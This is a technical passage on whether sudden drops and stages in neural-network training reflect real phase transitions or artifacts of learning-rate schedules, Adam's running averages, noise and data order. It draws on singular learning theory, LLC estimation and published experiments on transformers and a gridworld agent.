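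Some other explanations don't require a barrier. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports that in all 15 of its grokking runs, a control parameter crossed its critical value within the first 34 to 60 steps. After that, the state without the learned feature was a saddle, and the network took thousands of steps to leave it. The paper calls this plateau "metastable", but a run can leave a saddle without crossing a barrier.

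*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) also describes metastable escape. It finds that curvature across the direction of travel grows throughout the plateau, and that generalisation begins once a related measure reaches a critical level. If a run stayed in an unchanging phase until a rare fluctuation moved it out, nothing should build up beforehand, so a measure that predicts the transition suggests a slow drift instead.

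Researchers had already disagreed about whether grokking involves a barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner report that Rubin and colleagues proposed a first-order transition with an entropic barrier, while Zhang and colleagues found no such barrier and compared grokking to the slow relaxation of glass. Even linear regression can show grokking, and its squared error has no second minimum where training could get stuck.

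### Grokking as basin selection

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* separates the question of which solution the posterior prefers from the question of when training moves to it. In its account, the posterior prefers the generalising solution because it fits the training data about as well as the memorising one but has a lower LLC.

In one experiment, networks with squared activations and 1,024 hidden units were trained to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the possible sums. Over 100 seeds, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums improved, while training accuracy hardly changed. Higher learning rates gave a lower peak and a shorter delay before the improvement. The paper states that it does not derive SGD's behaviour from the theory. The shorter delay would also be expected if SGD were escaping a saddle point.

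The exact formulas for λ support the ranking less well than the measurements do. For this network, they give a λ of at most about 27,000 for memorisation and about 81,000 for a generic generalising solution. The generalising solution would have the lower value only if it effectively used fewer than about 344 of the 1,024 hidden units. The comparison is also uneven, because the memorisation formula holds the first layer constant while the generalisation formula lets both layers vary. Estimating λ for both solutions with all weights free would be more informative.

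If the ranking is right, loss on new data and λ both fall in grokking. Unless the constants differ greatly, the transition then has no Bayesian antecedent, and the delay comes entirely from the training dynamics. But memorisation isn't a single phase with a constant λ, since memorising ten sums requires a less complex solution than memorising a thousand. With few enough examples, memorisation could still be the simpler solution.

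### Better solutions that are hard to find

In some problems, the preferred phase is hard for almost any local search to find. A simple teacher–student example is the perceptron, which outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the teacher and student each have N weights, all either +1 or −1, and let R be the average product of their corresponding weights. They disagree on a fraction arccos(R)/π of random inputs.

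Partial progress earns little here. A student with 99% of its weights correct still gets 6.4% of the answers wrong.

In the small-β limit that Biehl and colleagues used, the free energy per weight is α·arccos(R)/π − s(R). Here α = βP/N for P examples and N weights, and s(R) is the logarithm of the number of students with overlap R with the teacher, divided by N. We calculated two thresholds from this formula. Up to α ≈ 1.70, the posterior prefers students with high error rates, still about 30% at that threshold, and above it the posterior prefers an exact copy of the teacher. But the high-error students remain a local minimum of the free energy until α ≈ 2.08.

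At α = 1.70, the barrier is about 0.055 per weight. For a sampler that flips one weight at a time, this barrier multiplies the escape time by about 60,000 with 200 weights and about 10²⁴ with 1,000. The unspecialised state of the soft committee machine persists for a similar reason.

Matrix completion is an example with continuous weights, here with a table that comes from a low-rank teacher matrix. Wang and Jacot show that a fit of the lowest possible rank is a local minimum when weight decay is weak, but finding the lowest-rank fit is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They also prove that SGD eventually reaches low-rank solutions with probability 1, but the proof relies on SGD happening to draw entries from only a few columns for a long stretch. For rank 1 in a 10 × 10 table, with weight decay 0.1 and learning rate 0.2, that stretch is on the order of 50 steps and has a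 probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰. Real jumps can happen sooner by other routes, but Wang and Jacot warn that the wait can be "absurdly large".

### Testing whether a run is stuck

The most direct test is to start some runs inside the phase the posterior favours. For the toy autoencoder, this means setting the initial weights to a 6-gon and training on the same 1,000 examples with the same learning rate and batch size.

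If these planted runs leave the phase, it isn't stable under SGD at this noise level, and longer training from the usual starting point won't make the network settle there. If they stay while ordinary runs never arrive, a run can remain in either phase for at least as long as the training lasted. This is compatible with trapping, but it doesn't show which phase has the lower free energy, because with little noise a run will stay near any minimum. The free energies have to come from a separate calculation or from sampling. The clearest result would be for both groups to eventually spend the same share of time in each phase, since the starting point would then no longer matter.

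The next test is to raise the noise for a while and then lower it. If ordinary runs move to the favoured phase and stay there after cooling, a barrier was probably holding them. If they return to the old phase, either SGD is biased toward it or the noise was too high for them to settle anywhere else. If they don't move, the result is ambiguous, because an entropic trap may hold them just as firmly at higher noise.

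In a successful case, Wang and Jacot trained a network on a 2 × 2 table with one missing entry, using strong weight decay and a high learning rate, and it jumped to rank 1 at about step 2,000. They then started copies from various points in the run with both settings lowered. Only the copies from after the jump got the missing entry right. Because both settings changed together, a test of noise alone would have to hold the weight decay constant.

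A third test is for hysteresis, where the switch between phases happens at different points depending on the direction of change. It involves slowly raising a setting such as weight decay, then lowering it, continuing from the current weights each time. In Ersoy and Wiesner's formulas, the weaker mode persists as weight decay rises to 0.351, although the solutions with and without it tie at 0.295. When weight decay falls, zero remains a local minimum all the way down, so the network needs noise to relearn the mode. Their phase diagram shows only one sweep, which one appendix describes as upward and another as downward, so it doesn't demonstrate hysteresis.

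Slow learning can also produce a gap between the two directions. Repeating the sweep ten times more slowly can distinguish this from the effect of a high energy barrier. If the gap nearly disappears, the network was just lagging behind. With a high barrier, the gap shrinks only slightly, because waiting ten times longer offsets only a small change in the barrier's height.

Finally, the tester can measure escape times over many seeds at two batch sizes. Changing the batch size alters the noise without altering the size of the steps, which avoids the ambiguity in the learning-rate sweep. For a constant, small learning rate, the expected results are:

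| What holds the run | Effect of doubling the batch size | Spread of escape times |
|---|---|---|
| Saddle | Slightly longer escape | Much smaller than the mean |
| High energy barrier | Exponential factor squared | About equal to the mean |
| High entropic barrier | Escape time about doubled | About equal to the mean |

Fifty seeds are enough to separate the narrow spread from the wide one. If escapes are memoryless, the measured ratio of spread to mean is typically within about 0.14 of 1. Ersoy and Wiesner used 50 seeds at each learning rate but report only averages, so their published results don't include this check.

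Estimates of the mean escape time must also include runs that never escape. If escapes are memoryless, the best estimate is the total number of steps all runs spend in the phase, divided by the number of escapes. If none of 20 runs escapes within 10,000 steps, the mean is at least about 67,000 steps with 95% confidence. That rules out a prediction of memoryless escape with a mean of 20,000 steps, but not one with a mean of 100,000.

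## Ruling out the learning rate and the optimizer as causes

Most large training runs change the learning rate as they go, and many use an optimizer that rescales its own steps. Either can cause a plateau and a sudden drop in the training curve, even if the network stays near the same solution throughout. Researchers have to rule out both causes before looking for a Bayesian antecedent.

### Learning-rate decay

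SGD's noise keeps the average loss above the minimum. In a direction with gradient-noise variance c, the excess is about ηc/(4B) for learning rate η and batch size B. Cutting the learning rate therefore lowers the loss even if the minimum does not change.

Suppose a quadratic loss has 100 directions, each with curvature 1 and noise variance 1, and the batch size B is 10. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the average loss settles about 0.263 above the minimum. If we cut η to 0.01, it settles about 0.025 above the minimum, and 90% of the drop happens within 115 steps. On a plot of 10,000 steps, this looks like a long plateau followed by a transition, even though the loss has a single minimum and the weights have only moved closer to it.

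*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar explanation for the loss curves of language models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. The schedule it studies briefly raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of training and lowers it quickly at the end. The loss stays high in the constant phase and drops sharply during the decay. The paper describes the loss as a steep valley with a river at the bottom. A high learning rate carries the network quickly downstream, but noise keeps throwing it up the sides.

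They tested this picture by measuring the loss along the straight line between two checkpoints. In the constant phase, the loss dipped between the ends, as expected if both checkpoints were on the sides of one valley. In the quadratic example, the midpoint has half the checkpoints' excess loss, about 0.13. In the decay phase, the loss fell steadily from the earlier checkpoint to the later one. A dip is therefore good evidence of noise, but a steady fall could also occur between a saddle and the solution beyond it.

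Some of the improvement during learning rate decay is real progress. When Wen and colleagues continued training from a decayed checkpoint, they reached a lower loss for the same compute than when they resumed from the end of the constant learning rate phase. In their toy model of word pairs, decay mainly improved predictions of words that are inherently uncertain. A score based on such predictions could therefore jump during decay even if the network developed no new mechanism.

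One can also compare the measured loss with the loss that the learning rate schedule alone would produce. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the loss curve of a model whose loss is quadratic in its weights, so the model has no separate phases. The formula closely matched SGD under several schedules, including a cyclic one, and the researchers also fitted it to language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters. If the loss drops in a way the fitted formula doesn't predict, the schedule probably isn't the cause. A good fit is weaker evidence that no transition occurred, because a change in one ability may barely affect the total loss.

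The most direct control is to restore the old learning rate after the drop. In the quadratic example, 90% of the excess loss that the drop removed returns within 11 steps. By contrast, a network that has moved to a new solution should stay there if that solution is stable at the higher rate.

### Warmup and the largest stable curvature

Each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from a minimum by 1 − ηa in a direction with curvature a. If ηa is greater than 2, the distance grows. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, must therefore stay below 2/η, which is 20 for η = 0.1.

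As the learning rate η rises during warmup, the maximum sharpness at which a solution is stable falls. Suppose training stalls near a solution with sharpness 30, which is stable only while η is below 0.067. If η rises steadily to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, the solution becomes unstable at step 667. With a warmup of 3,000 steps, this happens at step 2,000, and without warmup the network never settles there. Leaving this solution can be a real phase transition, even though the learning rate schedule determines when it happens.

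Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, report that when the learning rate crosses the limit, the loss rises sharply, the network moves to a flatter region, and the loss falls again. They call this a catapult. In networks whose sharpness was already falling, warmup produced one or more separate catapults, and a longer warmup made them later and smaller. In networks whose sharpness tended to rise, small catapults repeated for the rest of the warmup. So if an early spike and drop in the loss comes later and is smaller with a longer warmup, it is probably a catapult.

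Warmup also delays escapes from saddles. In the first saddle example, the network takes 694 steps to leave. If the learning rate instead rises to the same value over 2,000 steps, leaving takes about 1,660. The network makes the same move from the same saddle in both cases.

Training can stay close to the stability limit long after warmup. In full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η, sharpness often rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, a regime known as the edge of stability. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that this rise happens only if sharpness starts below the level at which it stabilises and the learning rate allows the increase.

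In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for this regime at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and added just enough curvature to cancel any negative curvature. They then simulated training on this modified loss at several learning rates, using the same batches each time, and recorded the lowest rate at which the weights moved far away.

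That rate was often close to the one in use, but not always. After a modest cut in the learning rate, training left the edge and could return later, but after a large enough cut it did not return during the run. This matters for anyone who uses curvature as an order parameter, because cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit on sharpness from 20 to 200, and the sharpness may climb for a while simply because the limit is higher.

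Cai and colleagues also found that some negative curvature persisted, although after warmup it was at most a tenth of the largest positive curvature. Their checkpoints were therefore not exact minima, which makes it problematic to apply the free energy formula to them directly.

The immediate effect of changing the learning rate can also be misleading. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, 2026) raised the learning rate at checkpoints of models with 22 and 130 million parameters, trained with a newer optimizer called Muon. The loss could rise at first but end lower once the schedule had finished. Branches with different learning rates should therefore be compared only after the same learning-rate decay.

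### Adam's running averages

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Each step is the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. β₁ and β₂ determine roughly how many past steps each average covers. With β₂ = 0.999, the average of the squared gradient covers roughly the last 1,000 steps.

This rescaling changes the length and shape of a plateau. If Adam averages over very few steps and the gradients have no noise, it moves each weight by η per step, however small the gradient is. With η = 0.001, it would leave the saddle in the first example after about 1,000 steps. Halfway through, the loss would have fallen by a quarter of its total drop, compared with about a thousandth under gradient descent. The network makes the same move, but the plateau almost disappears. If batch noise dominates the gradients,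 the denominator stays nearly constant, so Adam behaves more like SGD and the plateau returns.

Adam's averages can also produce loss spikes on their own. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a single weight θ on the loss θ²/2. As the gradient shrinks, the average of its square also shrinks, which increases the effective step size. With β₁ = 0.9, training becomes unstable once the effective step size exceeds 38. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, it crossed this threshold at epoch 782. The gradient then began to grow, but its square was still much smaller than the average, so the average kept falling until epoch 845. By then, the effective step size had risen by roughly another 37%. The average then rose, the steps shrank and the loss recovered.

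The same mechanism appeared in larger networks. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, all seven loss spikes occurred while the curvature along the gradient, rescaled by Adam's averages, stayed above its limit. Reducing β₂ made spikes less severe in this transformer and less frequent in a model with 187 million parameters. In a small network, increasing the constant in Adam's denominator to 0.1 at the start of a spike removed the spike.

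These controls show that Adam's averages help cause the spikes. They don't show that the network returns to its old solution afterwards, and Bai and colleagues suggest that some spikes may mark moves between basins. A tester should therefore compare the order parameters before and after each spike.

Resetting Adam's averages is a useful test but causes a disturbance of its own. The first step after a full reset moves every weight by about η. If batch noise dominates and β₁ = 0.9, this is more than four times the typical step of about 0.23η. The tester should do the same reset at a checkpoint far from any transition to see what the disturbance does by itself.

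### Batch size, weight decay and data order

A larger batch lowers the noise floor, just as a lower learning rate does. In the quadratic example, increasing B from 10 to 100 reduces the excess loss tenfold. The loss can therefore drop when a run increases its batch size partway through training.

Batch size may also affect stability. In Cai and colleagues' smallest model, training spent more time at the edge of stability with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences than with 256. They also adjusted the learning rate, weight decay and β₂ for each batch size, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of batch size. Still, someone who doubles the batch size to test whether noise drives an escape should check that the run hasn't moved onto or off the edge.

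Weight decay acts slowly, at a rate that depends on the learning rate η. In AdamW, the version of Adam common in language-model training, it shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ per step, where λ is the weight-decay setting. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by a factor of e in about 10,000 steps. If η is cut tenfold, this takes 100,000 steps, so a transition that depends on old weights decaying will come later. Changing λ also changes the rate of decay, but it alters which solutions the regularised loss favours, so the runs' final solutions have to be compared as well as the timing of their transitions. Plotting the prediction loss without the weight penalty prevents a fall in the penalty from being mistaken for better predictions.

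The order of the examples can create a repeating pattern in the training loss. *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon* (2024) describes runs, particularly with Adam, in which the training loss drops at the start of each epoch and then gradually rises. Reshuffling the examples every epoch contributes to this. At the start of an epoch, the next example was last used half an epoch ago on average, and by the end that gap has grown to one and a half epochs. If some of the benefit of training on an example fades, the training loss will rise as the gap grows. Sampling with replacement keeps the average gap at one epoch, and measuring the loss on a fixed set of held-out examples avoids the problem because the network never trains on them.

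### When the learning rate changes how much data SGD needs

The learning rate can change the training process itself, not just its speed. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) studies single-index models, in which the label depends on the input only through its component in one unknown direction. In d dimensions, random initial weights have an overlap of about 1/√d with that direction, and training stalls until the overlap grows.

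How long this takes depends on the information exponent p, which is the degree of the lowest-order nonconstant term in the label function's Hermite expansion. When the overlap is near zero, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to the overlap to the power p − 1, so a larger p means a longer plateau. For p ≥ 2, ordinary online SGD needs about d^(p−1) examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

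Some transformations of the label lower the exponent. Squaring z³ − 3z, for example, lowers p from 3 to 2. Tsiolis and colleagues analysed a method that can use the square. For each example, it first updates the output weight with learning rate η, then uses the new weight to update the direction, which adds a term proportional to η times the squared label. The method needs about d² or d/η² examples, whichever is smaller, so the learning rate affects the number of examples only when η is above about 1/√d.

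For d = 10,000, the change comes at η = 0.01. Below that, the method needs about 100 million examples regardless of η. At η = 0.1, it needs about one million. The learning rate summed over training can't account for this difference. With the largest stable learning rate for the direction in each case, that sum falls from about 100 to about 10.

The same kind of switch occurs when SGD takes two steps on each batch, but not in ordinary online SGD, which has only one regime. The end of the plateau is still a real change, because the network has learned almost nothing about the direction before it and a substantial amount after it. But a measure of training time that ignores the switch could be off by a factor of 100.

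Even a model whose loss has one minimum can have a transition whose timing depends on the learning rate. Park and colleagues trained a linear student with random initial weights to copy a teacher matrix of rank one. At first, the learned direction can't be distinguished from the random ones. Once it is strong enough, it appears as a separate eigenvalue of the weight covariance. For a square matrix and an initial variance setting of 1, this happens at step 69 with a learning rate of 0.01 and at step 7 with 0.1, according to their formulas. The loss is bowl-shaped throughout, so an abrupt change in an order parameter need not involve a second phase.

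### Choosing a time axis

Plotting the same run against a different measure of time can create or remove a plateau. Suppose the loss equals exp(−T), where T is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. The run uses η = 0.001 for 1,000 steps, 0.0001 for the next 2,000, and 0.001 for another 1,000. Plotted against steps, the loss falls from 1 to 0.37, then only to 0.30, then to 0.11. The middle of the run looks like a plateau, but the curve has no stages when the loss is plotted against T.

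Li and colleagues call summed learning rate "intrinsic time" because it tracks progress better than the number of steps does. But plotting against it can make a drop in noise look more abrupt. In the quadratic example, the 115 steps after the cut are about 1% of the run's steps but only about 0.1% of its summed learning rate. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) explains why no single axis suits both progress and noise. Lowering the rate reduces new noise but also leaves less intrinsic time for learning and for forgetting old noise.

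Counting tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads) causes a similar problem when the batch size changes. If the batch becomes four times as large and progress per step stays the same, progress per token falls to a quarter, which can look like the start of a plateau. A logarithmic axis can also make a smooth curve appear to have a plateau. For example, exp(−T) falls by less than 10% between T = 0.001 and T = 0.1, which takes up two decades of the axis, and then by almost 95% over the next decade and a half.

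*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) checked for such artifacts in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Attention heads that follow grammatical relations appeared suddenly, well after warmup had ended and while the learning rate was falling steadily. The change remained abrupt when plotted against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point, or the approximate length of the path they had travelled, instead of training steps. It appeared in all three random seeds and when a continuous score replaced accuracy. A sudden increase in step size is therefore an unlikely explanation. Replotting can't show whether the transition would have happened under another schedule; testing that requires new runs.

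### A control protocol

The tester should choose the order parameters and define the date of a transition before starting. The following tests all begin from a checkpoint on the plateau, saved with its optimizer state and position in the data:

1. **Hold the learning rate constant.** Run one branch at a constant rate and another on the original schedule, with the same batches. Repeat both with several batch orders.
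2. **Shift the schedule.** Start the decay earlier in one branch and later in another. For a transition near warmup, rerun from the beginning with different warmup lengths.
3. **Match the noise.** Give checkpoints from before and after the transition the same short decay, then compare their losses and order parameters. Restore the original learning rate and see which changes last.
4. **Change the optimizer state.** Reset Adam's averages in one branch. In another, load the averages from a later checkpoint of the same run. Averages from a different seed won't work, because its neurons play different roles.
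5. **Switch to plain SGD.** Choose a learning rate that gives a similar initial rate of progress. If SGD doesn't make the transition, start another SGD branch just after it to see whether the new solution is stable.
6. **Repeat everything over seeds.** Compare branches from the same seed in pairs, since seeds can differ more in their dates than the treatments do.

Shifting the schedule is especially informative because starting the decay earlier makes a drop caused by lower noise happen sooner but delays an escape from a saddle. Suppose a network needs another 1,000 steps at the full learning rate to leave a saddle. If the rate falls to a tenth after 500 steps, the rest of the escape takes 5,000 steps, so the network leaves after 5,500.

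A real phase transition can occur at a training step that depends on the learning rate schedule. To identify one, we compare the network before and after the change at the same noise level and check whether it has moved to a different solution. Only a claim about when the transition happens has to predict how the schedule shifts it.

| Result | Likely explanation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss drops at decay and rises again when the rate is restored; order parameters, compared after equal decay, don't change | Lower noise floor | No change of phase |
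| Order parameters change during decay and revert at the old rate | The new solution is unstable or short-lived at the higher rate | Possible change of phase, but only at low rates |
| Earlier decay delays the change, and its dates agree in summed learning rate | Escape from a saddle or slow drift | Possible change of phase; the clock must include the learning rate |
| The change happens at the same learning rate for every warmup length | Loss of stability | Change of phase only if the network settles in a new solution |
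| A spike disappears with lower β₂, and order parameters match before and after it | Delay in Adam's averages | No change of phase |
| The drop repeats every epoch and is absent on held-out data | Data order | No change of phase |
| Adam makes the transition but SGD does not | SGD is slower, or the transition depends on Adam | Undecided; run SGD longer and start it beyond the transition |
| The change persists at a constant rate, after a reset, with SGD and across seeds | Neither the schedule nor Adam's state is necessary | Good candidate for a change of phase; look for its antecedent |

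## What has been measured in transformers and reinforcement learning agents

Nobody can list the phases of a network with millions of weights or calculate their learning coefficients exactly, so researchers save checkpoints during training and sample weights near each one. Four studies have used such samples to look for signs of Bayesian transitions. Because they mostly measure training, they can show that a transition is compatible with the antecedent claim, but not that the same transition occurs in the posterior.

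### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

To estimate the LLC at a checkpoint w*, researchers start an SGLD chain there and add a force that pulls the chain back, which we can call a tether. The chain samples weights w with a density proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − γ·|w − w*|²/2),

where γ is the strength of the tether. The estimate is nβ times the average amount by which the samples' loss exceeds the checkpoint's loss. In a quadratic bowl with d directions and no tether, this average excess is d/(2nβ), so the estimate is d/2, the correct value of λ.

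The tether changes the result. In a direction with curvature a, it reduces the contribution from ½ to

½·nβa / (nβa + γ).

Directions with curvature well below γ/(nβ) therefore add little to the tethered estimate. Unlike the true λ, this estimate depends on how steep a quadratic direction is.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used this method on a language model with about 3 million parameters and a regression transformer with about 50,000. For the language model, they set nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, so a direction needs a curvature of at least 4.6 to count for half its proper value or more. For the regression transformer, they set nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3, which gives a threshold of 0.2.

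The chain needed a strong tether because most checkpoints are not minima. If the loss slopes downwards at the checkpoint, the chain drifts towards lower loss. From the density above, we calculate that a gradient of length s lowers the estimate by (nβ·s)²/γ. With the language model's settings, a gradient of length 0.1 lowers it by 0.05, but a gradient of length 1 lowers it by 4.7. Weakening the tether increases this error until the chain escapes and the estimate becomes negative, as happened in the toy autoencoder.

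The step size can also spoil the estimate, because the chain diverges if the steps are too large and doesn't settle within its allotted steps if they are too small. Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints. They recommend plotting the running estimate against the number of sampling steps to detect divergence, slow convergence and escapes.

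### Rankings and magnitudes

Even a stable estimate may be far from the true λ. A typical estimate for the language model is 100, which at nβ = 21.7 means that the sampled networks' average loss is 4.6 higher than the checkpoint's. The five training stages that Hoogland and colleagues identified lowered the loss by about 4.5 in total. The sampler therefore raises the loss by about as much as training lowered it, whereas λ describes the loss very close to a minimum.

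Comparisons between checkpoints are more reliable. Hoogland and colleagues used the same random noise for the chains at every checkpoint, which smooths the LLC curve without changing its overall shape. They also compared two versions of the regression loss at eight checkpoints and found the same ranking, although the estimate for the last checkpoint changed noticeably.

Ranking the λ estimates correctly is enough to tell whether λ rises when the loss falls, which is what the antecedent claim requires if the constants are equal. The order claim also requires comparing the sizes of the increases. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor wouldn't affect that comparison, but the tether reduces some directions' contributions more than others, so it could change the comparison. The clock claim depends on critical sample sizes, and calculating those requires the actual magnitudes of λ.

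### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each LLC curve and divided training at the points where its slope with respect to the logarithm of training time was zero or close to it. They then looked for changes in the network's behaviour and internal structure within each stage. LM stands for the language model and LR for the regression model:

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
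|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learned which token tends to follow another |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Began using position; learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Some attention heads began to focus on the previous token |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads formed |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |
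| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learned to predict zero, ignoring the examples in its input |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learned to use those examples |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Got worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights went to zero |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse of the weights spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

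The stages were fairly reproducible. The first four language-model stages and all five regression stages appeared with all five random seeds. In three of the five language-model runs, the last stage split into two. The LR5 increase is small given the sampling noise, which gave repeated regression estimates an average standard deviation of 4.2.

The match between LLC stages and behaviour suggests that the estimate reflects a real property of the network. For example, the language model's predictions were closest to simple word-pair statistics near the boundary between LM1 and LM2. However, Hoogland and colleagues looked for behavioural changes after they had found the boundaries, and with enough measures some changes will fall near any boundary. Choosing the measures first and comparing the LLC boundaries with randomly placed ones would be a stronger test.

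In the regression model, the LLC estimate behaved differently from ordinary curvature. Two curvature measures detected only one of the four boundaries, and for part of LR2 the LLC rose while curvature fell. Hoogland and colleagues report this comparison only for this model. The language model's curvature threshold is 23 times higher, so its LLC estimates are more likely to reflect curvature.

These results provide little support for the claim that training and the posterior share critical points. A flat stretch in the LLC curve is not necessarily a plateau in the loss, and the language model's stage boundaries are hard to see in its loss curve. The sampler also explores only the neighbourhood of each checkpoint, so it cannot show whether that neighbourhood ever dominates the posterior.

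Under the antecedent claim, the LLC should rise as the loss falls. It does so in stages LM1, LM2 and LM4, but in LM3, LR3 and LR4 both the loss and the LLC fall.

Whether the order claim holds depends on how we divide the run. The LLC rises by 11 per unit drop in loss in LM1, 18 in LM2 and 22 in LM4, so the ratio increases, as the claim requires. But LM3 and LM4 build parts of the same induction circuit. If we treat them as one transition, their ratio is 12, which is lower than LM2's. The ratio also falls if we include LM5, where it is about 5.

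The magnitudes can't be used to predict when stages occur in training. Putting the LM1 values into the critical sample size formula gives about 42 tokens, which is less than a single training sequence of 1,024 tokens.

### A general solution that gives way to a specialised one

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, came closer to testing an antecedent because they compared two known solutions. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters to predict numbers from examples. Each input sequence followed a linear rule with eight coefficients, drawn from a fixed list of M rules. The network could solve the task in two ways:

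- The general solution is ridge regression, which estimates the rule from the examples and works for rules outside the list.
- The specialised solution memorises the M rules and averages them according to how well each fits the examples. It is more accurate on the training rules but worse on new ones.

Networks trained on 16 to 128 rules first approached ridge regression and then moved towards the specialised solution, so their loss on new rules fell and later rose. With fewer than six rules, the networks went directly to the specialised solution. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there. Panwar and colleagues had already observed the temporary ridge solution, so that part of the result does not depend on LLC estimates.

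Carroll and colleagues explain the pattern as a tradeoff between loss and complexity that changes with M. As M grows, memorisation becomes more complex and improves accuracy by less. At intermediate M, memorisation has lower loss but higher λ than ridge regression, so the posterior should concentrate on ridge regression at small n and on memorisation at large n.

The measurements broadly agree with this explanation. The loss gap between the ideal versions of the two solutions shrinks as M grows. The LLC of the specialised networks rises with M and overtakes that of the ridge networks at about the value of M where the temporary ridge solution first appears. This supports the antecedent claim more directly than a rising LLC curve would, because the explanation also predicts how the transition changes with the data.

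The comparison is still not between a matched pair of phases, because the LLC for ridge regression comes from networks trained on very many rules and the LLC for memorisation comes from networks trained on few. Neither LLC was estimated at the temporary ridge solution in a run that later moved away from it. Some of the sampling chains for the specialised networks had also not fully settled, which could shift the value of M at which the two LLCs cross.

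LLC estimates along the training runs are less clear. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the LLC rose sharply near the turn away from ridge regression. For larger intermediate values, the rise was weak or absent, possibly because a general decline in the LLC hid it.

The learning rate is another possible cause of the turn. It rose steadily for the first 50,000 of the 150,000 steps, and every turn happened during that warmup. The turn came at step 2,570 with 16 rules and at step 14,700 with 128 rules. The second turn was 5.7 times later in steps but about 33 times later in summed learning rate, so the size of the delay depends heavily on which measure of training time is used. The rising rate could also have made the ridge solution unstable. Repeating the runs with several warmup lengths would help separate these effects.

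The networks that never leave ridge regression are a problem for any mapping from training time to ever larger sample sizes. If the specialised solution has lower loss, the posterior must eventually prefer it, however many rules (M) there are. With 256 rules, the network began to leave ridge regression at step 29,700, so extrapolation would put the departure for 362 rules well before the end of training. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the network may have been too small to memorise so many rules, needed more training, or lost the ability to change. They also consider that training may differ from Bayesian selection here. None of these explanations would refute the antecedent claim.

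### A gridworld agent

Elliott and colleagues studied an agent that controls a mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The environment has only 14,520 states, so they could calculate the agent's regret exactly. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible expected reward. In the runs used to compare LLCs, the cheese was in the top-left corner 40% of the time and in a random position otherwise.

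Training typically passed through three phases. In the first, the mouse moves up or left at random. In the second, it heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it can on the way. In the third, it takes a shortest path to the cheese wherever it is. Across 25 seeds, the mean LLC estimates were 28 (SD 6), 126 (SD 47) and 329 (SD 85). If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, a random run's estimate in one phase is lower than another run's in the next phase about 98% of the time. The LLC estimates therefore rank the phases clearly, although Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they produced the most runs with both transitions.

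Regret fell and the LLC rose at both transitions, which supports the antecedent claim. The study defines phases by the agent's behaviour, so the rise in the LLC isn't built into the definition of a stage. However, the free energy formula the paper proves has the same limits as Watanabe's. It automatically covers only the best solutions, such as the third phase, and it doesn't cover saddles.

We can also test the order claim with the exact policies. Ignoring the time limit on episodes, we calculate a regret of 0.51 in the first phase, 0.37 in the second and 0 in the third. The LLC rises by about 700 for each unit that regret falls at the first transition and by about 540 at the second, but the order claim requires the second ratio to be larger. With these values and equal constants, the posterior would go straight from the first phase to the third at about 5,000 trajectories, so the second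 phase, where training has a long plateau, would never dominate.

This doesn't refute the order claim. The second phase would dominate at some sample sizes if its LLC were below about 110. Its estimated LLC is 126, with a standard error of about 9, and the tether may distort the estimates for the three phases differently.

### Influence between training examples

Lee and colleagues tested the prediction that the influence of one training example on another peaks when two phases are equally probable. They trained a small linear network to classify animals and plants, estimated the influences by sampling, and checked the estimates by retraining without individual examples. The two methods gave similar curves over training. Removing an example for only a short period did the most damage when its estimated influence was highest.

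The retraining experiments are good evidence that an example's effect depends on when in training it appears. The agreement with the sampled curves is less impressive, because Lee and colleagues reported results for the sampler settings that correlated best with retraining. Neither result shows that the posterior was split between two phases. In those settings, the tether keeps a weight with no other forces on it within about 0.014 of the checkpoint, while the weights of a learned mode are around 1. The sampler therefore probably never reached the next phase, and the peaks in the sampled curves more likely reflect the changing slope and curvature near the checkpoint.

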